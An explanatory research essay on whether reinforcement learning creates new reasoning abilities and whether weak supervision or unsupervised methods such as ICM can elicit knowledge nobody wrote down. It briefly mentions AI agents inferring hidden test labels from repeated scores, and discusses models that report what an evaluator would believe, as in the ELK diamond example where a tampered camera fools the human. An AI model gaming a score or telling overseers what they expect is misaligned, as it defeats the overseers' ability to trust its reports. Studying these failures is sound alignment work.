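*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, though some of the starting models for the programming and image tasks had already learned to follow instructions. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when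 each had 128 attempts per problem.

A hypothetical test with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, so its average pass@1 is 11%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A 90% of the time but never solves B, which raises its average to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

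Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a similar result for 29 problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

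Leaked answers could have inflated some of these results. Many of the base models came from the Qwen2.5 family, which includes the model that had apparently memorized many MATH-500 problems. A model that sometimes reproduces a memorized solution will have a high pass@256 even if it can't solve similar new problems. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, which are less likely to have leaked.

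They also leave open whether much longer training would change the result. The comparison is least informative on problems the base model can already solve, because success on them is little evidence of a new ability. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that the case against reinforcement learning depends on such problems.

### Building new procedures from old parts

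Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills. They first taught a model individual operations on strings of text, then rewarded it for correctly applying simple combinations of them. It learned to handle longer combinations than it had trained on. When they rewarded it only for individual operations, it got better at those but didn't learn to combine them.

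In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on data they controlled completely, because a pretrained model might already have known something about combining operations. The model's task was to shorten strings of letters using fixed rules. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a".

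On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the test problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. The researchers could check every step and saw that the model had learned valid shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", that never appeared as single steps in the pretraining data.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasingly hard levels, with 16 attempts per circuit. Before this training, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied one shortcut that it had never needed in training.

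This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create procedures the model almost never used before. However, the problems were hard only because the researchers limited answer length. With more space, the model could in principle have solved them using simple rules it already knew. Learning a faster method is a smaller advance than learning to solve a problem that its existing methods could never solve.

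The new shortcuts also depended on pretraining. When the pretraining data contained few examples of several shortening steps in a row, the model never reliably learned to combine steps, even if the data included plenty of single steps.

### Why the first success matters

Reinforcement learning of this kind has nothing to reward until the model succeeds at least once. In the most common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score zero and none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of eight.

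In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit (starting again from zero after nine). Applying them in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The test problems required two to four operations, and the model had to get every step right.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
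|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations and 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |

The table gives each model's accuracy on one attempt before and after reinforcement learning. In the middle row, all three models could do both operations almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned to combine them. This is probably because Gemma already produced a few correct answers that training could reward. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning.

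This may explain why other studies disagree. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models combine steps in longer problems only if they had already seen some two-part examples. Without those examples it had no effect, even though the models had the individual skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero after reinforcement learning on most problems that need a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports little transfer to tasks that require an operation the model has never learned.

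Reinforcement learning can work better with a small amount of outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models on competition mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. When a teacher model also supplied worked solutions to about 20 problems in each of three rounds, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the base models.

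Both sides of the debate seem to be right about different situations. If a model already succeeds often at a task, reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what it can already do. If success is rare but possible and the model has the component skills, reinforcement learning can build new procedures from them. It does little if the model never succeeds. Most of this evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, so the boundaries between these cases could be different for the largest models.

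No human teacher can supply worked solutions for superhuman tasks, so the first success has to come from easier versions of the task or from a very large number of attempts. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself, so one side won every game that wasn't a draw. OpenAI's 10,000 agents had the advantage of many attempts. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof will almost certainly fail in 256 attempts, but with ten million it will almost certainly succeed, and a proof checker can identify the attempt that worked. There is no comparable checker for whether a huge program is safe.

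### An unwritten answer and a missing ability

Most questions people could ask a model have no written answer. The product of two random 20-digit numbers is almost certainly not in any pretraining dataset, but the data does include explanations of long multiplication. The absence of an answer from the data is therefore only weak evidence that a model can't find it.

Likewise, pretraining data can't include a verdict on the million-line program if nobody had written it yet, but it does include a vast number of smaller programs, bug reports and code reviews. It probably lacks an example of a person reliably checking a program that large and complex. Human text can therefore supply most of the skills a superhuman task requires without including an example of anyone doing the whole task well.

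"Latent" knowledge is therefore ambiguous. A model may represent the answer as soon as it reads the question, as the models in BrainBench apparently did. Or it may have to reason for hours first, and until then it contains no answer to elicit. In most weak-to-strong experiments on language tasks, the student and the strong ceiling model both give an immediate yes or no. A model that could find the right answer only after long reasoning would appear not to know it, and PGR would not count that ability as part of the gap.

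Burns and colleagues expect that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. That is plausible when the model has to keep track of the user's request to write the code. A model is less likely to know whether its code is safe if reinforcement learning only rewarded it for passing tests. It needs to know whether the code will pass, but it may never have worked out whether the code has a security hole that the tests don't cover.

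A model may also fail to use an ability because of how its pretraining data describes people. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were. One possible reason is that most human writing about unsolved problems describes people failing to solve them. If so, pretraining data could limit a model to human performance even on problems it is able to solve.

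## Can weak supervision bring out knowledge that nobody wrote down?

Weak supervision can probably bring out some knowledge that nobody wrote down, but the best-known example worked better without weak labels. Language models can tell whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post more often than people can. When researchers let a model label the posts itself, it became about as accurate as it did with the true answers, and more accurate than it did with labels from people.

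### Two concepts that fit the same labels

When people already know the answer, several concepts can lead the student to it. For the decay question, "the true answer", "the textbook answer" and "what most people would say" all give alpha, so the weak labels only have to get the student to use any one of them. When people don't know the answer, only "the true answer" helps, and the student has to infer that this is the concept the labels are meant to teach.

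Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond to explain the difficulty. The system predicts what a security camera will show, well enough to detect when a thief has tampered with the camera. Its developers want it to answer questions about the room, so they train it on cases simple enough for people to label.

The system could learn to describe its own understanding of the room, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video. Both approaches give the same answers in training. After a theft that fools someone watching the video, the first would give the answer that the diamond is gone, and the second would give the answer that it is safe.

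A small model's labels may do little to distinguish the truth from what people would answer. Suppose people would answer 950 of 1,000 yes/no training questions correctly. On those 950, the truth and the human answer are the same, so the labels fit both equally well. On the other 50, suppose the small model repeats the human mistake 30 times and answers correctly 20 times. The human answers then match only 10 more of the 1,000 labels than the truth does. With so little evidence, what the student learns depends mostly on which concept is more salient to it or more clearly represented.

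In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, a model that always maximizes its reward will give the evaluator's answers instead of its own. They also prove that the model may still learn to give the evaluator's answers when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some later.

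The second result applies to training methods that don't favor any model over others that do equally well in training. Real training does favor some models, since gradient descent learns some patterns sooner than others. The result therefore rules out a guarantee of honest answers, but a particular method could still produce them. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal activations.

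### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

In an experiment described earlier, Burns and colleagues put the weak label in every prompt, so the student could imitate its supervisor by copying one word.

Plain fine-tuning gave an average PGR of only 0.002. The confidence loss averaged 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. With an uncertainty of 0.108, that average isn't clearly different from zero, although the loss did produce real gains on several tasks.

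The confidence loss probably failed because it takes effect gradually, and the student may already have learned to copy the supervisor by the time it does. In that case, the loss would reinforce answers copied from the supervisor instead of the student's own.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because copying a word from a prompt is easier than predicting what a person would answer. But a superhuman model that predicts people well could find the human answer almost as easily as it could copy a word from the prompt.

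Another of the team's experiments is more encouraging. On some of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original student, while full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning the student on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones raised the probe's accuracy to 78%. The weak labels had made the correct answers easier to find in the student's activations, even though the student's own answers were less accurate than the probe's. But the probe needed correct labels, which nobody would have for a superhuman task.

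### Letting the model label its own data

If weak labels encourage imitation, one alternative is to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a base model labels a dataset with no outside answers. The method looks for a set of labels that predict one another and don't contradict one another:

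score = α · Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the model can guess each label from the rest. The weight α, usually 50 at the start, sets how much this matters compared with contradictions. For the decay question, labeling both "alpha" and "gamma" as true would be a contradiction. Without the penalty for contradictions, the model could make every label easy to predict by marking everything true.

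There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model finds most likely after reading the other labeled examples.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
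4. It keeps the change if the whole set's score has gone up. If the score has gone down by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks over time.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, and researchers then use the finished labels to prompt or fine-tune the model.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor start. With the team's settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step but only about a 21% chance at the thousandth.

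The table shows test accuracy for Llama 3.1 models after training on different labels. The 8-billion-parameter model did the math task, and the 70-billion-parameter model did the others.

| Task | ICM's labels | The dataset's labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this math solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
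| Alpaca: which chatbot response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Blog posts: which one did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

On Alpaca, ICM did better than human labels, but this doesn't show that the model knows more than people about helpfulness. Each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority view of four, so a model that predicts human consensus well could beat the training labels.

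### Telling an author's gender from blog posts

The blog task is the most relevant test of ICM because its answer key is the bloggers' self-reported gender rather than human judgment. Each item pairs a post by a man with a post by a woman, and the model has to say which one the man wrote.

Wen and colleagues hired five experienced readers and writers, all native speakers, to do the same task. They got 60% of 100 test pairs right, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With ICM's labels, the model got about 80% right, the same as with the true labels.

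Prompting the model with human labels worked less well, but there were only 48 labeled examples, and people had got 53.8% of them right, which is barely better than guessing. The experiment shows that near-random labels can fail to bring out an ability. A larger set of labels with 60% or 70% accuracy might have worked better.

The model also needed little help to beat people by this measure. A follow-up study, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), found that the untrained model was right about 75% of the time when simply asked. Wen and colleagues had measured about 65%, possibly because of a different prompt. If the higher figure is right, the model had already covered about three-quarters of the distance between the human readers and the 80% ceiling.

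### Could the blog corpus have leaked?

The posts and their authors' genders have been public for years. The Blog Authorship Corpus contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 bloggers, gathered from blogger.com in August 2004. According to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, each blog is a separate file whose name includes the blogger's gender and age. New copies of the posts keep appearing. For example, *PersonalBench* (2026), a test of how well models imitate individual writers, includes posts by 200 of the bloggers in its release.

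A model could have trained on the posts without seeing the answers, since a copy without the file names would also lack the genders. But a copy of the original blogs might have included the bloggers' names or profiles.

We can estimate how much memorization would explain the result. Suppose the model did no better than people on unfamiliar pairs, getting 60% right. To reach 80% overall, it would have to know the answers to half the pairs from memory. Recognizing either author is enough to get a pair right, so the model would need to recognize about 29% of the authors.

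The model could have recalled some of the blogs from pretraining. In *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), the base version of Llama 3 8B named the author of 33% of a set of literary excerpts without any training on the task. But published fiction is copied and discussed far more than an unknown blogger's diary from 2004, so recall could have added a few points but probably doesn't explain most of the 20-point lead over people.

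Leakage in the broad sense is much more likely. *Effects of age and gender on blogging* (Schler, Koppel and colleagues, 2006) reported that a blog's vocabulary can reveal its author's gender. *Mining the Blogosphere* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues) described differences in style and topic, including how much bloggers wrote about themselves or the outside world. So people had already written down how to do the task, even though ordinary readers do it badly. The model may also have learned the same patterns from millions of other texts by men and women.

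Posts written after the model's pretraining would make a better test if the researchers kept the writers' self-reports private. The model could not then recall the test items, but its pretraining data would still include the published research.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and declared that poem the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

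A language model can easily tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in its pretraining or instructions linked mentioning the sun to being a better poem. ICM finds labels that fit the model's existing idea of a good poem, so it can't discover an arbitrary preference like this one.

Weak labels could help here, because they contain information about the supervisor's preferences. Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 pairs and picks the sun poem 60% of the time. The sun rule would match about 600 labels, while an unrelated rule would match about 500, give or take 16. A student that considered the sun rule at all would have strong evidence for it. The main advantage of weak supervision over methods that use no labels is that it can point a student toward a concept the student wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

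The same advantage becomes a problem when the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern. The labels then point the student toward the mistake, as in the earlier example of reviewers who chose the tidier program.

### What later tests found

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's labels, even with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%. On the blog task, they peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. A user without the correct answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop.

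Much simpler methods also worked, however. In one, the model labels some examples, reads those labeled examples in its next prompt, and uses them to label more. This matched prompting with correct labels on the blog task. Combined with a rule against contradictions, it recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between the untrained model and prompting with correct labels on the three other datasets. So the finding that models can label these datasets well has better support than the case for using ICM to do it.

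Even random labels recovered 53% to 93% of that gap, because they showed the model what kind of answer to give. A model that improves by 10 points or more when given a few randomly labeled examples must have had knowledge that the first prompt didn't bring out, and that knowledge could include leaked answers. This weakens one of Wen and colleagues' arguments against contamination, which is that the untrained models' near-chance scores on three of the datasets would be surprising if the answers had leaked.

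The TruthfulQA result has a separate problem, because the rule against contradictions used the answer key. It required the same label for answers that were both true or both false. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. Once the model labels London wrong, the rule requires Saint Petersburg to be labeled wrong too, even if the model is uncertain about it. The effect may be modest, because Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule lowered accuracy only moderately.

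Wen and colleagues' strongest evidence against leaked test answers comes from another experiment, in which they used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's production data. They say this data was not in the model's pretraining data. A chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with these labels scored as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it was worse at math and coding. Still, people have written a great deal about what makes a response helpful, so the model didn't have to know anything that people don't.

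### When another concept is more salient than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested datasets containing a feature more noticeable to a model than truth. For each math problem, they added a distraction to one of two solutions, chosen at random. When the distraction was a character in the prompt who agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense by less than 2.

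They also used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt to identify the accurate statements, almost every method sorted them mainly by political leaning. This resembles the human-simulator problem, because the model can divide the data consistently in more than one way and defaults to the division most natural to it.

Most methods also failed to show when a question had no clear answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions and compared how confident each method was about the two. A method that was equally confident about both would score 50% on their measure, and none of the unsupervised methods reached 60%. A user might therefore trust a confident answer to a question the model can't answer.

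These tests covered prompts and probes, including a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, but not weak-to-strong training. The confidence loss could have the same weakness, since it also reinforces the student's own answers.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods like ICM work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the probability the model gives to all of them together, with each answer's probability calculated given the earlier ones. It proves that, within a certain family of methods, favoring coherent answers gives the best worst-case guarantee when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the correct answers.

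On this theory, ICM replaces the weak supervisor with what the model absorbed from its pretraining text. If that text consistently repeats a mistake, the mistaken answers may be the most coherent. Shrivastava and colleagues give the same reason for doubting that their simple methods would bring out superhuman knowledge.

### Criticism instead of labels

A weak supervisor might be able to notice a gap in an argument without knowing the answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model criticized a larger model's answers, and the larger model then revised them. On 60 competition math problems, the small model alone got 40% right and the larger model alone got 71.7%. The larger model got 75% after revising.

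That improvement is only two problems, and some of it may come from having a second try. On an instruction-following test, criticism raised another large model's accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1%. But when the researchers deliberately reused criticism that had made an earlier answer worse, accuracy still rose to 68.3%. Having the model revise its answers without any criticism would show how much the critic contributed.

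Jin and colleagues then trained the large model to answer as if it had already read useful criticism. They selected the useful criticism partly by checking whether the revised answer was correct, which requires an answer key. For questions nobody can answer yet, the method would need another way to select criticism.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of different quality, telling it how good each one is, and later asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This might encourage the model to go beyond its human evaluators, but it could also take "ideal" to mean the best human evaluator it has seen.

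### Scoring answers without human judges

Any test of these methods on superhuman tasks needs correct answers that don't depend on human judgment. Records are the easiest source. A blogger's self-reported gender is one example, and a medical test result that a doctor couldn't have guessed from a patient's notes would be another. Records are easy to use in large numbers, but because somebody has already written the answers down, researchers need to keep them private. They also need to check that the test item doesn't give the answer away, as a blog post would if its author mentioned being a father.

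Testing predictions against later outcomes avoids this problem, since nobody can leak a result that doesn't exist yet. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers predicted its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle confirmed the prediction with a telescope in September 1846. His observation showed that the astronomers were right, so nobody had to judge their reasoning to find out.

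Human predictions can still leak. The astronomers' calculation was only about 1 degree off, so a model that had read it could have "predicted" Neptune's position without doing any astronomy. To show superhuman knowledge, a model would have to beat the best published forecasts. The researchers would also have to record its answers before the outcome and make sure a model tested afterward had no access to newer text.

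Waiting to see whether a forecast was right can take years, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether a 70% estimate was accurate. Some questions never get an observable answer, such as whether a program contains a security hole that nobody ever finds. Contradictions between estimates can expose some errors before the outcome is known. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), a language model's separate estimates for three mutually exclusive outcomes of Brazil's 2026 election added up to 131%. At least one estimate must be too high, but the sum doesn't show which.

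Proof checkers can verify an answer immediately, however hard it was to find, but they work only for questions that people can state formally, and people can state them badly. In the earlier test on Erdős problems, most of the technically correct solutions didn't answer the question Erdős had meant to ask. Checkers also don't test whether a proof is new, so they will accept one the model copied from an old paper.

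With any of these sources, the scores can leak answers if researchers use them too often. Anthropic's AI agents, for example, worked out some hidden test labels from repeated PGR scores.

Mathematics may offer the best test of whether a student reports the truth or human opinion. Researchers could fine-tune a model on a weaker model's true/false labels for some conjectures, then test it on others that mathematicians settled after its pretraining ended. The most useful test items would be conjectures that experts got wrong, such as the Erdős conjecture about equal distances.
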